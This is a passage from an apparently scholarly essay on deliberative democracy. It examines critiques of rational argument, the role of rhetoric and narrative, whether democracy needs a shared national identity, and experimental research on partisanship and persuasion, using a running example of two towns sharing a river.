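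The philosopher Seyla Benhabib replied that these forms of speech belong to informal life and cannot become the language of legislatures, because laws must rest on reasons the public can share. She is right that nobody could calculate a household's ration from the story about the cistern. But Young wanted these forms to supplement argument, and the growers may need to hear the story before they see why anyone should calculate the ration differently. John Dryzek, in *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), accepts all of Young's forms if they coerce no one and connect the particular case to something general. He applies the same tests to argument. The woman's story passes both tests if she adds that no household should depend on a gate it does not control.

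In *論審議的多元溝通模式*, a paper in Chinese on modes of communication in deliberation, Wu (2022) likewise defends rhetoric and narrative that meet minimum norms. Wu thinks they can serve different functions at different stages of decision-making, and that admitting them would somewhat reduce the exclusion Young describes.

### Who sounds reasonable

Sanders (1997) makes a harsher criticism in *Against Deliberation*. She admits that opposing deliberation seems irrational, since deliberation promises to resolve conflicts by having citizens offer each other reasons. But she objects that some people are much better placed than others to sound reasonable, whatever the merits of what they say. She cites research on American juries, in which men talked more than women and jurors tended to choose high-status men as foremen. She also warns that observers who assume deliberation requires mutual respect may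 wrongly conclude from an orderly discussion that the participants respect each other.

Sanders proposes that people begin with testimony, stating their own perspective to the wider group without first having to look for common ground. Scudder (2015) groups her with Young among critics of the means of deliberation, who argue that allowing only rational argument favours those already in power, including white men.

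A deliberative democrat can reply that Sanders's complaint relies on a deliberative standard. Unequal juries are objectionable because everyone should have an equal voice, which is one of Habermas's own conditions, and the remedy is to run discussions better. Testimony also needs hearers who will weigh it, and a council that has heard forty testimonies still has to decide about the water. This reply is sound but incomplete. Sanders's argument concerns whether people are taken seriously as well as whether they get to speak, and a chairman can give a shy farmer ten minutes to speak more easily than he can make the council weigh what she says.

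The political philosopher James Tully adds that communities differ in how they reason together. As Gormley explains, Tully thinks that people who find the dominant style of deliberation foreign have to stay outside or conform to it. Those who conform gradually take on the "form of identity and comportment" typical of those who practise it. Tully calls this the unfreedom of assimilation. On his account, the rules of deliberation can produce a shared identity even if nobody required one beforehand. Suppose upstream elders speak in order of age, with a silence after each speech, while people downstream interrupt each other and regard silence as consent. If the joint council adopts the downstream custom, the elders will either learn to interrupt or have their silence counted as consent.

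Habermas's conditions leave such questions of manners open, because a rule of silence and a rule permitting interruptions can each give everyone a fair chance to speak. The councils can therefore argue about which to adopt. But a custom that forbids young women to speak violates the condition of equal voice, and a deliberative democrat should say so. Tully could answer that the councils must already follow somebody's manners while they argue about manners. That is true, but the same side need not always adapt. The councils could meet upstream one month and downstream the next, and follow the host's customs.

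### Why rhetoric came back

Critics have objected most to the expectation that speakers stay calm. Young argued that a dispassionate tone is often a rhetorical device that makes self-interested claims look neutral. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass answered the demand to argue more and denounce less by saying, in words Gormley quotes, that "it is not light that is needed, but fire". Asking for calm argument about slavery meant treating it as a question on which reasonable people might differ.

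A 1993 debate in the United States Senate shows how an impassioned speech can change minds. Senators had voted 52 to 48 in favour of renewing a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag, the flag of the slaveholding states in the American Civil War. Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black senator, then spoke angrily against it, and the Senate reversed itself by 75 votes to 25. She had shown her colleagues that what many of them took for a routine courtesy was an insult. Admittedly, she was a fellow senator and so had the right to address them. Gutmann and Thompson praise her speech but call it a "nondeliberative" step towards deliberation. Gormley objects that this places rhetoric outside deliberation, as something to fall back on when proper argument fails. His objection seems right here, since the senators' anger or shame came from understanding what the emblem meant, and that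 bore directly on their vote.

Theorists who widen deliberation to take in rhetoric and storytelling often relax the sincerity requirement as well, as Bächtiger (2010) and his co-authors observe.

Simone Chambers, in *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere*, agrees with most of Young's defence of rhetoric but thinks it addresses the wrong objection. On her reading, Plato's main complaint was that rhetoric is one-way communication. She recalls the scene in the *Republic* where Thrasymachus gives a long speech and tries to leave, but his listeners make him stay and defend it. Most political speakers instead address crowds or cameras, and can succeed without answering a question.

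Chambers calls speech "plebiscitary" if the speaker cares more about winning support than about the merits of the argument. Such speech can be unemotional, as when a minister calmly repeats a phrase that did well in opinion polls. Deliberative rhetoric makes hearers think and see their situation differently, even if they cannot answer on the spot. Her example is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream". Speakers can use either kind of rhetoric whether or not they resemble their audience. A speaker who tells grain farmers only that he grew up among them comes close to pandering, which Plato feared in orators, while a foreigner who explains the gauge readings and asks what the farmers would give up first is engaging their judgement.

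Chambers does not want theorists to retreat into small, well-run forums, because most citizens will never attend one. They will still hear speeches, and she hopes that more discussion among citizens would make them harder to fool.

### Bonding and bridging

Speeches also differ in whom they are meant to reach. In *Rhetoric in Democracy* (2010), Dryzek distinguishes bonding rhetoric, which strengthens the ties within a group, from bridging rhetoric, which tries to reach people whose outlook differs from the speaker's. Suppose the woman from upstream speaks in her own town on Monday:

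"Our grandparents dug this canal with their hands, and nobody from the grain country lifted a spade. We have kept the rites. If we give them one measure today, they will want two tomorrow."

On Tuesday she speaks in the downstream hall:

"You remember the summer when our sluices closed and your children drank muddy water. We tell that story differently, and I won't ask you to accept our version. You have no reason to trust my word, so send someone to read the gauge with us every morning."

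Monday's speech appeals to ancestors and rites that matter only upstream and presents the neighbours as a threat. In Tuesday's speech, the speaker starts from a downstream memory, admits that the towns see it differently, and offers something her hearers can check. She needed to know what they remembered and why they distrusted her, but she did not claim to resemble them or belong with them. Aristotle expected a speaker to learn much the same things about an audience.

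Real speeches are harder to sort. King spoke in 1963 to a largely Black crowd in Washington and, through television, to millions of white Americans. He compared the founding documents to a promissory note on which the country had defaulted. The comparison could strengthen the marchers' resolve and reach white viewers at the same time. Unlike the woman from upstream, King could quote documents that both audiences regarded as their own, so his appeal to white viewers rested partly on a common citizenship.

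Bonding can also prepare people to speak to outsiders. Downstream labourers who have never addressed their council may first need to meet among themselves and discover that they share a complaint. Bridging two groups can also exclude a third. For example, the Tuesday speech would win more applause if it blamed the drought on herders in the hills, who are not in the hall.

Dryzek therefore thinks that preferring bridging to bonding rhetoric is an improvement but sometimes misleads. He would ask instead whether rhetoric helps to create an effective deliberative system, meaning the whole network of forums, media and assemblies through which a society argues. As Kock and Villadsen (2012) point out in *Citizenship as a Rhetorical Practice*, he still wants a way to tell defensible rhetoric from undesirable rhetoric. But his test can lead to uncomfortable conclusions. He judges that the Australian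 politician Pauline Hanson, who was willing to use racial stereotypes, left her country more deliberative, because views that had been marginal or half-formed became clear enough for others to engage with.

Gormley asks why the people she stereotyped should accept this. He compares the case with the hostile rhetoric about Travellers and Gypsies in Britain that preceded the mass eviction at Dale Farm in Essex in 2011. That rhetoric provoked a countermovement that built solidarity among the people targeted, but they had also suffered intimidation and violence. Gutmann (2007), in *The lure & dangers of extremist rhetoric*, doubts even that such rhetoric benefits the system, because she thinks it blocks compromises that would leave every side better off. Dryzek may be right that ugly speech sometimes has good effects, but a benefit to the system does not justify the speech to the people it harms.

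Gormley prefers to judge a speech by whether it openly gives its listeners good reasons for a decision, a standard he finds in Aristotle's idea of rhetoric as an art. He concedes that no principle will reliably separate honest speakers from manipulators, so audiences must judge case by case. Monday's speech does badly by his standard, even if the anger it arouses eventually leads both councils to negotiate, because its listeners learned nothing about how much water the grain needs.

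## Whether deliberation needs a common nation

When King quoted the founding documents in 1963, his white viewers belonged to the same nation as the marchers in front of him. Some political philosophers think democratic argument depends on this bond. They ask citizens to feel that they are one people despite their differences. This is the strongest political form of the claim that deliberation needs a shared identity.

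### Mill on nationality and free government

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill describes a nationality as people united by sympathies they do not share with outsiders. These sympathies make them more willing to cooperate with each other and make them want a government of their own. Descent, language, religion and geography can all contribute, but Mill thinks the strongest cause is a common political history, with its memories of pride and humiliation. He claims that free institutions are "next to impossible" in a country made up of different nationalities.

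Part of Mill's argument is about language and media. He thinks representative government needs a united public opinion, which people without fellow-feeling cannot form, especially if they read and speak different languages. They read different newspapers, hear different speeches and trust different leaders, and people in one part of the country do not know what opinions are circulating in another. Translators and a common newspaper could reduce this separation. People who speak the same language but follow different news channels can also be ignorant of each other's opinions.

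Mill also says that the same laws affect the sections differently, and that each fears the others more than it fears the state. A ruler can exploit this fear. Suppose a prince governed both towns on the river and offered the upstream council first use of the water if it helped him tax the downstream town. The council might well accept, because it could not count on the downstream council to refuse a similar offer. Both towns would then have less power over the prince. They lack the mutual trust that Mill expects to come from fellow-feeling.

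Identity matters most in his remarks about the army. Soldiers fire more readily on a crowd they regard as foreign, so a government could hold down two countries by keeping its Hungarian regiments in Italy and its Italian regiments in Hungary. This is a serious point about resisting tyranny, but it has little to do with whether Hungarians and Italians could have reasoned with each other.

Mill admits exceptions. The Swiss have a strong sense of nationality despite their different languages and religions, and the peoples of Hungary live so intermingled that they have to accept equal laws. A defender of his view can reply that the Swiss do have the sentiment, whatever produced it. This is fair as long as we can detect the sentiment without inferring it from the fact that free government works.

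Belgium is a harder test. Mill thought its Flemish and Walloon provinces had much more national feeling for each other than for the neighbouring countries where their languages were spoken. Today Flemings and Walloons mostly vote for separate parties and follow separate news media, and after the 2010 election their politicians took 541 days to form a government. Belgium remained a democracy throughout, which suggests that such divisions make self-government harder but not impossible.

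Mill preferred that small nationalities merge into larger ones. He thought a Breton was better off as a French citizen than as a "half-savage relic of past times". French schools later punished children for speaking Breton. If a nation has to exist before citizens can reason together, somebody may have to create it without reasoning with them.

### Miller on trust

In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller argues that citizens who want to decide by argument must often moderate their demands, and that they will do so only if they trust others to do the same in turn. Citizens of a state of millions cannot build this trust through acquaintance, as villagers can, so Miller looks to nationality, a belief that people belong together and have a history, a territory and a public culture of their own. He does not require common descent, and he wants national identity to stay open to debate so that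 immigrants can help to change it.

Danielle Allen also thinks that compromise depends on people taking turns to give way. Miller differs from her mainly in his last and weakest step, from trust to nationality. Nationality may be only one source of trust among strangers. The political scientist Bo Rothstein argues that people trust strangers largely because courts, police and officials treat everybody impartially. If he is right, decent institutions could explain why some countries have both trusting citizens and strong national feeling. Miller and Sundas Ali later examined the survey evidence and found only mixed support for his argument, with results depending on how researchers measured national identity.

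Miller could answer that impartial institutions need citizens willing to create and pay for them, and that such citizens usually belong to a nation already. This is plausible for a welfare state, but the two towns can start with something smaller, such as keeping promises, which Allen expects to build trust.

### Kymlicka on language

Will Kymlicka puts more weight on language. In *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001) he writes that "democratic politics is politics in the vernacular", meaning the language ordinary people speak. He argues that most citizens feel comfortable debating politics only in their own tongue. Those who can debate in a second language usually have more education, so debate across languages tends to become debate among elites. Even fluency is not always enough, because political talk has its own rituals and allusions. A Dane with excellent English may not see why "winter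 of discontent" makes a British audience groan. Kymlicka thinks ordinary Danes would rather debate, in Danish, what Denmark should do about Europe than join a single debate with all Europeans.

Kymlicka's argument is more about comprehension and confidence than belonging. A common language is different from a common nation, since Austrians and Germans both speak German but belong to separate nations, and the Swiss are one nation with several languages. Kymlicka, a Canadian, defends self-government for Quebec and for Indigenous peoples, so he expects one state to contain several debates in several languages. He does not conclude that every state needs a single nation.

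People in one of these debates still need a way to influence people in another. Interpreters can serve a council of twenty, and translation software lets people read foreign newspapers. But if the two towns spoke different languages, a downstream baker who could follow every word in translation might still hesitate to interrupt an upstream lawyer. A common language is probably the hardest to replace of the conditions that defenders of the nation propose, and a shared identity would not by itself give people one.

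### A public without a people

European politicians and lawyers faced these questions when the Maastricht treaty of 1992 created the European Union. In *Does Europe Need a Constitution?* (1995), Dieter Grimm, then a judge on Germany's Constitutional Court, argued that a constitution could not yet make the Union democratic. He reasoned that a parliament represents citizens only if parties, associations and news media connect it to them between elections, and in Europe almost all of these were national. He considered the lack of a common language the greatest obstacle. Most of his argument concerns media and organisation. Identity matters in it mainly because citizens need some sense of belonging together, though not common descent, to accept majority decisions and share burdens.

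Habermas replied in the same journal, accepting much of Grimm's description but rejecting the idea that a people has to exist before its democratic institutions. He argued that citizens form a political identity partly by arguing and voting together under common laws. Europe's nations had emerged in a similar way, as people who knew only their own region came to think of themselves as French or German through newspapers, schools, armies and elections. He expected a European constitution to encourage the parties and media that Grimm found missing. In later essays he explained that this did not require one newspaper for the whole continent, because national publics could report each other's debates and respond to them.

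The evidence since then favours neither side decisively. Turnout in European Parliament elections fell from 62 per cent in 1979, the first direct election, to under 43 per cent in 2014, then recovered to about 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution. The French argued about it passionately, but mostly with each other and in French, much as Kymlicka would have predicted. Grimm was right that a shared parliament does not quickly produce a shared public. Habermas can still argue that institutions help to produce one over generations. But his comparison with nations is less encouraging than it looks, because governments built nations partly through conscription and compulsory schooling.

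### Whether a constitution can hold people together

Habermas calls the loyalty that citizens of such a union would need *constitutional patriotism*. The political scientist Dolf Sternberger made the term known in West Germany in 1979, and Habermas took it up in the 1980s, when some historians wanted Germans to recover a more conventional national pride. Constitutional patriots feel attached to principles such as equal rights and free elections, which they understand through their own country's history. Germans and Americans can therefore hold the same principles but associate them with different memories. Habermas hopes this attachment can support *solidarity among strangers*, a willingness to accept defeats and pay taxes for people one will never meet, because all of them share in making the laws they live under.

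Critics object that principles are too abstract to motivate anyone. A German who loves equal rights has as much reason to admire Portugal's constitution as Germany's, so her principles give her no more reason to pay for roads in Saxony than in Portugal. Miller complains that constitutional patriotism does not determine where a community's boundaries should lie or give the community a sense of its past. Margaret Canovan, in *Patriotism Is Not Enough* (2000), argues that defenders of constitutional patriotism tacitly rely on existing nations.

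Jan-Werner Müller, in *Constitutional Patriotism* (2007), answers that the theory describes how people who already share institutions should relate to those institutions, and was never meant to draw borders. This deals with the objection about Portugal, but it implies that Canovan is partly right, because most people share institutions with those whom history made their compatriots.

The objection also has more force against solidarity than against deliberation. People can listen to an argument from someone they would never pay taxes to support. But when deliberation ends in a compromise, somebody has to give something up and needs a motive to do so. In July 2020 the governments of the European Union agreed to borrow 750 billion euros together and to give more than half of it to member states as grants. They did so without a European nation, but only after four days of hard bargaining, in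 which several richer countries insisted on smaller grants. Each government also wanted to keep its trading partners' economies from collapsing, so a shared economic interest may have motivated them as much as solidarity did.

### Whether every "we" needs a "they"

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, doubts that a wider identity can escape the problems of a narrower one. She draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt held that politics consists in distinguishing friends from enemies, and that a democracy has to be homogeneous and exclude whatever threatens this. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), Mouffe rejects the requirement of homogeneity but agrees with him that people can form a "we" only by contrast with a "they". If she is right, people who came to see themselves as Europeans would still define themselves against non-Europeans.

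Mouffe thinks conflict between groups cannot disappear, so she wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries rather than as enemies to destroy. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but fight over what these mean. She does not expect argument to reconcile them, because she thinks coming to accept an adversary's view is more like conversion than rational persuasion.

The premise about "we" and "they" is true if it means only that a group has non-members. But the non-members need not be hostile, or even be other people now living. Germans who valued their constitution after 1949 defined themselves largely against their own country's recent past. The two towns could call themselves the people of the river, in contrast to everyone who drinks from another river. But Mouffe is right to warn that a speaker can make such a "we" more exciting by finding it an enemy, such as the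 herders in the hills.

John Dryzek replied to Mouffe in *Deliberative Democracy in Divided Societies* (2005). He writes about places where one group's identity consists partly in denying another's, as when two peoples each claim the same land. He doubts that passionate confrontation will convert anyone there, because people tend to hold on to their identities more firmly when they are attacked. He also thinks Mouffe says too little about how adversaries would reach a decision. He is equally critical of power-sharing among the groups' leaders, because it keeps ordinary citizens out of the argument between the groups.

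Dryzek proposes keeping much of the deliberation at some distance from government, in the media, associations and informal meetings. Each side has good reason to fear losing an argument that immediately determines who will rule. He also suggests discussing people's specific needs instead of their identities. For example, a believer upstream can admit that children downstream need clean water without admitting anything about the prophet. Organisers of forums in divided societies have since tried this approach.

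This reply is persuasive about how strangers can start to talk, but it leaves two difficulties. First, somebody eventually has to decide, and those who hold power may ignore what people have worked out elsewhere. Second, some needs are tied to identity. If the upstream priests say they need the spring to run freely during their rites, the councils cannot discuss that need without discussing the priests' faith.

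### Experiments with a wider identity

Social psychologists have tested whether reminding rivals of a wider identity improves relations between them. According to their *common in-group identity model*, people will extend some of their favouritism towards their own side to a rival once they see him as a fellow member of a larger group. In *Americans, not partisans*, Levendusky (2018) applied the model to Democrats and Republicans. In the first of three survey experiments, he reminded a randomly chosen group of participants of their American identity, then asked all participants to rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

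The reminder made people about five degrees warmer towards the other party. Shorter reminders in the other two experiments had smaller effects. Republicans who received the first reminder also rated President Obama more warmly, but Democrats did not, which gave Levendusky evidence that the reminder did more than put people in a generous mood. It also led participants to attribute more good qualities to their opponents, but did not change the number of bad ones.

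Levendusky also used a survey of about 6,000 people from the summer of 2008. Those interviewed near Independence Day rated the rival presidential candidate between 1.72 and 3.63 points higher. Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels (2020), in *No Additional Evidence that Proximity to the July 4th Holiday Affects Affective Polarization*, questioned 363 people in nine waves in 2019 and found no similar effect. At their strict threshold, they had only a 68 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as Levendusky's largest, and a 10 per cent chance for his smallest, so their test was not decisive. They asked people whether they would be friends with supporters of the other side, which is different from rating a candidate. They also suggest that the holiday may have become more partisan by 2019, when Donald Trump marked it with a military-style parade.

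The largest test is by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They randomly assigned 32,059 American partisans to one of 25 short online treatments or to a control condition. They measured animosity from 0 to 100 by combining a feeling thermometer with a choice about how much of 50 cents to give a supporter of the other party. Average animosity in the control group was 68.1, even though the participants already shared a nation.

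One treatment lowered animosity by 9.20 points with a text saying that Democrats and Republicans share an identity as Americans, which includes supporting democracy and rejecting violence. Another lowered it by 10.22 points by telling participants that most people in both parties belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of the conflict that the news media stir up. But a video of British people bonding despite political disagreements lowered it by a similar amount, 10.47 points, without telling Americans that they belonged to a common group. Seeing opponents treat each other decently may therefore reduce animosity as much as appealing to a wider identity.

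These results also bear on Mouffe's claim. The exhausted-majority text presented the news media as a villain, but the text about American identity did nearly as well without naming an enemy. A video that presented the super-rich as a common enemy of most Democrats and Republicans lowered animosity by less than two points. In this experiment, a wider "we" evidently had an effect without a hated "they", though one short video cannot refute a theory of politics.

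About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues retested ten of the treatments that had reduced animosity, and six still did. On average, the remaining effect was about a third of its original size. They concluded that lasting change would probably require repeated exposure or changes to institutions.

Outside the United States, the results are weaker. In *Does Collectivism Make a Difference*, Park and Warner (2024) ran survey experiments in South Korea and the United States. Reminders of national identity raised national pride much more in South Korea, but reduced hostility only indirectly and to a limited extent. In the winter of 2023–24, researchers showed Swedes and Danes a picture of their national flag on a flagpole or on a birthday cake (*The Unifying Magic of the Unwaved Flag*). Swedes who saw a flag became more willing to have contact with political opponents, but they did not think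 better of their opponents' character or dislike rival parties any less. The researchers found no effect in Denmark.

### Warmth and reasoning

People can feel warmer towards opponents without reasoning better with them. A Republican can rate Democrats ten points higher while understanding their arguments no better. Huddy and Yair (2020), in *Reducing Affective Polarization*, separated warmth from agreement in an experiment with 937 participants. Reading about warm relations between rival leaders reduced people's hostility, but reading that the leaders had compromised on policy did not. Two councils might therefore reach a sound compromise that leaves their towns as hostile as before.

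Voelkel and colleagues measured eight outcomes, none of which required participants to hear and answer an opponent's argument. The closest was bias in judging politically awkward facts, such as whether the other party's president had won lawfully. Treatments that reduced animosity more also tended to reduce this bias more, with a correlation of 0.45 across the 25 treatments. Reducing animosity may therefore remove one obstacle to reasoning. But the exhausted-majority text, among the best at reducing animosity, also increased people's support for undemocratic practices by their own party, such as refusing to accept a lost election.

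A common identity can even leave people less able to judge their situation. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Tamar Saguy and colleagues gave one of two groups of students the power to divide course credits between them. Before the division, some pairs of groups talked about what they had in common, and others talked about their differences. Talking about what they had in common led members of the weaker group to expect a fairer division, but the stronger group did not divide the credits any more equally. If the upstream council invited its neighbours to a river festival before the talks, downstream families might enjoy it and then be slower to ask for a key to the sluice.

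## Whether people are persuaded only by their own kind

The experiments on national identity mostly measured warmth, but others have tested whether people change their opinions when someone outside their group gives them a reason to.

Goodman and Bagg (2021), in *Preaching to the Choir?*, give reasons to think that people seldom revise their opinions when they hear a relevant fact or a new argument. Deliberative theorists expect them to, but Goodman and Bagg cite research on political behaviour which suggests that opinions mostly grow out of group identities such as party, race and religion. People tend to interpret facts in ways that support their group's beliefs. When their behaviour departs from their stated opinions, their group identity often predicts it better. An argument against an opinion may therefore leave the identity behind it unchanged. Goodman and Bagg accept that deliberation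 can correct factual errors or uncover a compromise that benefits both sides. But they doubt that it achieves much outside small, carefully designed forums, or on questions of power and morality, where opinions depend most on identity.

### Persuasion, conversion and mobilisation

Goodman and Bagg distinguish three ways in which speech can change people's politics. *Persuasion*, in their narrow sense, changes people's opinions directly. *Conversion* leads people to give up an old identity or adopt a new one. *Mobilisation* changes what people think an identity requires of them, or which of their identities matters most.

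Suppose an upstream grower comes to support an equal division of the river. The gauge readings may have persuaded him, or he may have converted by joining a downstream temple. Or a speaker may have mobilised him by arguing that a true descendant of the canal diggers shares water in a drought, or by getting him to think about the plan as a father. Goodman and Bagg admit that the three processes overlap, and the grower might be unable to tell which one changed his mind.

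Preachers have long tried to change how people see themselves, so Goodman and Bagg turn to American, mainly Protestant, writing about sermons. A preacher is supposed to proclaim the same message to friendly and hostile listeners, and to base it on a text they already regard as an authority. She usually wants a lasting change in their lives more than a particular decision that day. By contrast, the British politician Tony Blair promised to be "tough on crime, tough on the causes of crime". He used voters' existing desire for toughness to draw their attention to causes such as poverty. The slogan probably helped him win an election, but it didn't challenge their demand for toughness.

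Goodman and Bagg's main example of political preaching is the speech Frederick Douglass gave to an anti-slavery society in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. His listeners already opposed slavery, but he did not spare them when he condemned their country's Independence Day celebrations. He then praised the Constitution as a document of liberty and called on them to complete what the founders had begun. Goodman and Bagg think he wanted to convert some listeners into committed abolitionists and to make existing ones more militant.

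Douglass told his white listeners that the Fourth of July was "yours, not mine". He was trying to change their identity from outside, using texts they revered. So even if opinions depend on identity, outsiders may still be able to change a group's opinions. Goodman and Bagg say that preaching treats the categories of "like" and "different" as fluid. They acknowledge that they cannot prove it changes politics more than argument does, because its effects are slow and hard to measure. They also recognise that it fits poorly with democratic give and take, since a preacher who delivers the same message whatever the response has little reason to learn what her listeners think.

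### When one's own party speaks

The best evidence for the view that people are persuaded only by their own kind comes from experiments in which people learn where their own group stands. In *Processing of Persuasive In-Group Messages* (1990), Diane Mackie, Leila Worth and Arlene Asuncion reported two experiments in which American students read messages from members of their own group or another one. On an issue that concerned their group, a fellow member's arguments persuaded them only if the arguments were strong. When the arguments came from an outsider, their strength made little difference. The students seem to have paid closer attention to fellow members, as well as agreeing with them more readily. If so, outsiders must first get people to consider their arguments at all.

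Geoffrey Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, found a much larger effect in four experiments with American students. For the first, he chose 48 strong liberals and 31 strong conservatives. Each read an invented newspaper report, which they believed was real, about a welfare policy. The generous version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus medical insurance, food stamps and other help. The stringent version paid $250, with little else. Cohen randomly varied whether the report said that 95 per cent of House Democrats and 10 per cent of House Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse. After he excluded seven students, the average support on a scale from 1 to 7 was as follows.

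| Policy and supporters | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported even a stringent welfare policy if Democrats did, and conservatives supported even a generous one if Republicans did. On average, their own party's support raised a policy's rating by 2.31 points among liberals and 2.80 points among conservatives. In a second experiment, liberals who did not know the parties' positions preferred the generous policy, by 4.75 to 3.31. Liberals who learned either that Democrats supported the stringent policy or that Republicans supported the generous one preferred the stringent policy, by 5.00 to 3.20. The parties' positions influenced students who knew a lot about welfare just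 as much as other students.

Students who knew the parties' positions still thought about the policy. In the third and fourth experiments, they remembered as many details and listed about as many thoughts as those who did not know them. But in the fourth, which was about a job training programme, knowing that Democrats opposed the programme changed what liberals thought it was, making them more likely to imagine menial work and less likely to imagine good wages. When Cohen asked them to write an editorial that they believed would inform policy makers, 76 per cent of those who had not heard the parties' positions wrote in favour, but 71 per cent of those who knew that Democrats opposed the programme wrote against it. In all four experiments the students denied that their party had influenced them much.

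Following one's party can be reasonable. A liberal who reads a short report about a complicated bill may assume that Democrats have seen a problem with it that she missed. Cohen similarly says that people can safely assume that fellow members share their values on issues that matter to the group. But the students credited the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government rather than their party, so they probably would have had trouble noticing when their party had misled them.

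The table also gives some evidence that the students noticed what the other side was proposing. When the opposing party supported the policy, liberals rated the generous version 1.20 points above the stringent one, and conservatives rated the stringent version 0.62 points above the generous one. Each group was less hostile to opponents who had moved towards its own values. When their own party supported the policy, each group preferred the other version, so the two patterns roughly cancelled out in the averages. Cohen had not predicted this, and only about nine students read each combination. He suggests, among other explanations, that people trust speakers who argue against their own apparent bias. A downstream farmer might likewise listen more readily to upstream growers who proposed cutting their own share.

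These experiments show that a party's position can outweigh the contents of a policy. They do not show that arguments from outsiders have no effect, because Cohen never compared students who had read an opponent's case with students who had not. The samples were also too small to detect a modest effect.

### Arguments from the other side

Much larger experiments have since looked for modest effects. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that people from opposing groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. After reading an article in favour of immigration, for example, both supporters and opponents view immigration slightly more favourably. He contrasts this with the theory of *motivated reasoning*, which holds that people distort evidence to protect the conclusions they want. Some versions of the theory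 predict a backlash, in which an unwelcome argument makes people more certain of their original view.

Coppock and two colleagues tested this with a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat income tax of 14.5 per cent. They randomly assigned people to read it or to read nothing, then asked everyone to rate a flat tax from 1 to 7. One sample was 860 people from an online labour market, and the other was 518 policy professionals, such as journalists, lawyers and political staff.

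In the online sample, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 points among Democrats. Among the professionals, support rose by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 points for Democrats, though the Democrats' increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. No group moved away from the senator's position. After ten days, the online Republicans kept 80 per cent of their change and the online Democrats 58 per cent, while the professionals kept less than half of theirs.

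Coppock emphasises that the two parties moved in the same direction. But the online Republicans moved about twice as far as the Democrats, and the difference is larger than chance would easily explain. The article identified its author, a senator, as a Republican, so he may have persuaded his own side more easily. Republicans may also have found a flat tax more appealing whoever proposed it. Either way, the senator changed some Democrats' minds despite his disadvantage with them.

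Coppock finds the same pattern in many other experiments, among people who differ in age, race, sex and education as well as party. A typical article or video changes opinions by about five percentage points, and between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days. He found no backlash in any of his experiments. He excludes messages that only say which groups support a policy, since these can push opposing groups in opposite directions. His results are therefore compatible with Cohen's. A speaker can persuade Democrats with an argument for a flat tax, then undo the effect by adding that Republicans strongly support it.

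In life the two usually arrive together, so it matters whether people still take in an argument when their own leader opposes its conclusion. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this on 24 policy issues with 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. They told some American partisans that Donald Trump or Joe Biden, whichever led their party, took the opposite position to the message. What they wanted to know can be written as an equation:

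support = *a* + *m*·*M* + *l*·*L* + *k*·(*M* × *L*)

*M* is 1 for people who read the message, *L* is 1 for people who learn that their leader disagrees with it, and each is 0 otherwise. The message alone changes support by *m*, and the leader's opposition alone changes it by *l*. If loyalty makes people less open to the argument, *k* will cancel some or all of *m*.

Suppose 40 of every 100 downstream voters support a plan to share the water. An upstream pamphlet adds 6 supporters, and the downstream mayor's opposition removes 10. If voters respond to each separately, 36 will support the plan after hearing both. If the mayor's opposition makes them ignore the pamphlet, only 30 will.

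Tappin and his co-authors found the first pattern. The leaders often influenced people more than the messages did, but the study found no evidence that the leaders made the messages less effective. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated a leader's position and an argument as two separate pieces of evidence. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results, which held up under several further checks.

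This result suggests that argument can have an effect even when a leader is hostile to it, though the pamphlet's side still loses the vote in the example. The leaders in the experiment only stated their positions, whereas real leaders and friendly media also give reasons. Survey participants also read what the researchers gave them, but many downstream voters would throw the upstream pamphlet away.

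In a discussion of Coppock's book with Druckman and other critics, Diana Mutz asked how people could ever reach consensus if, as Coppock found, opposing groups move in parallel. If 80 per cent of people upstream and 20 per cent downstream support a plan, and the same speech adds five points in each town, the gap is still 60 points. But the gap may exist partly because the towns hear different things, which Coppock considers one of the likely causes of disagreement between groups. If each town heard more of the arguments the other hears, they could move towards each other. Mill's worry about separate newspapers would then have more to do with what people read than with whether they feel they belong to one nation.

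### Strangers on the doorstep

Unlike an article, a visitor can ask and answer questions, and may also be more persuasive than a politician. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes research on ordinary people trying to change one another's political opinions, and suggests that they can do it better than politicians and pundits. The least successful persuaders emphasised how much they knew about politics. Bombarding people with facts to prove them wrong did not work well either.

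Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied conversations between strangers in Miami, where campaigners feared a backlash against a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They recruited 1,825 registered voters to an apparently unrelated online survey and randomly assigned each household to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. Fifty-six volunteers and staff then went door to door, and 501 of the voters answered. Follow-up surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later included dozens of unrelated questions to hide their connection with the visit.

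The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to explain their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged them to connect that experience to what transgender people go through. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

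Voters who had this conversation rated transgender people about ten points higher on a feeling thermometer than voters who had talked about recycling. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference lasted the full three months and appeared among both Republicans and Democrats.

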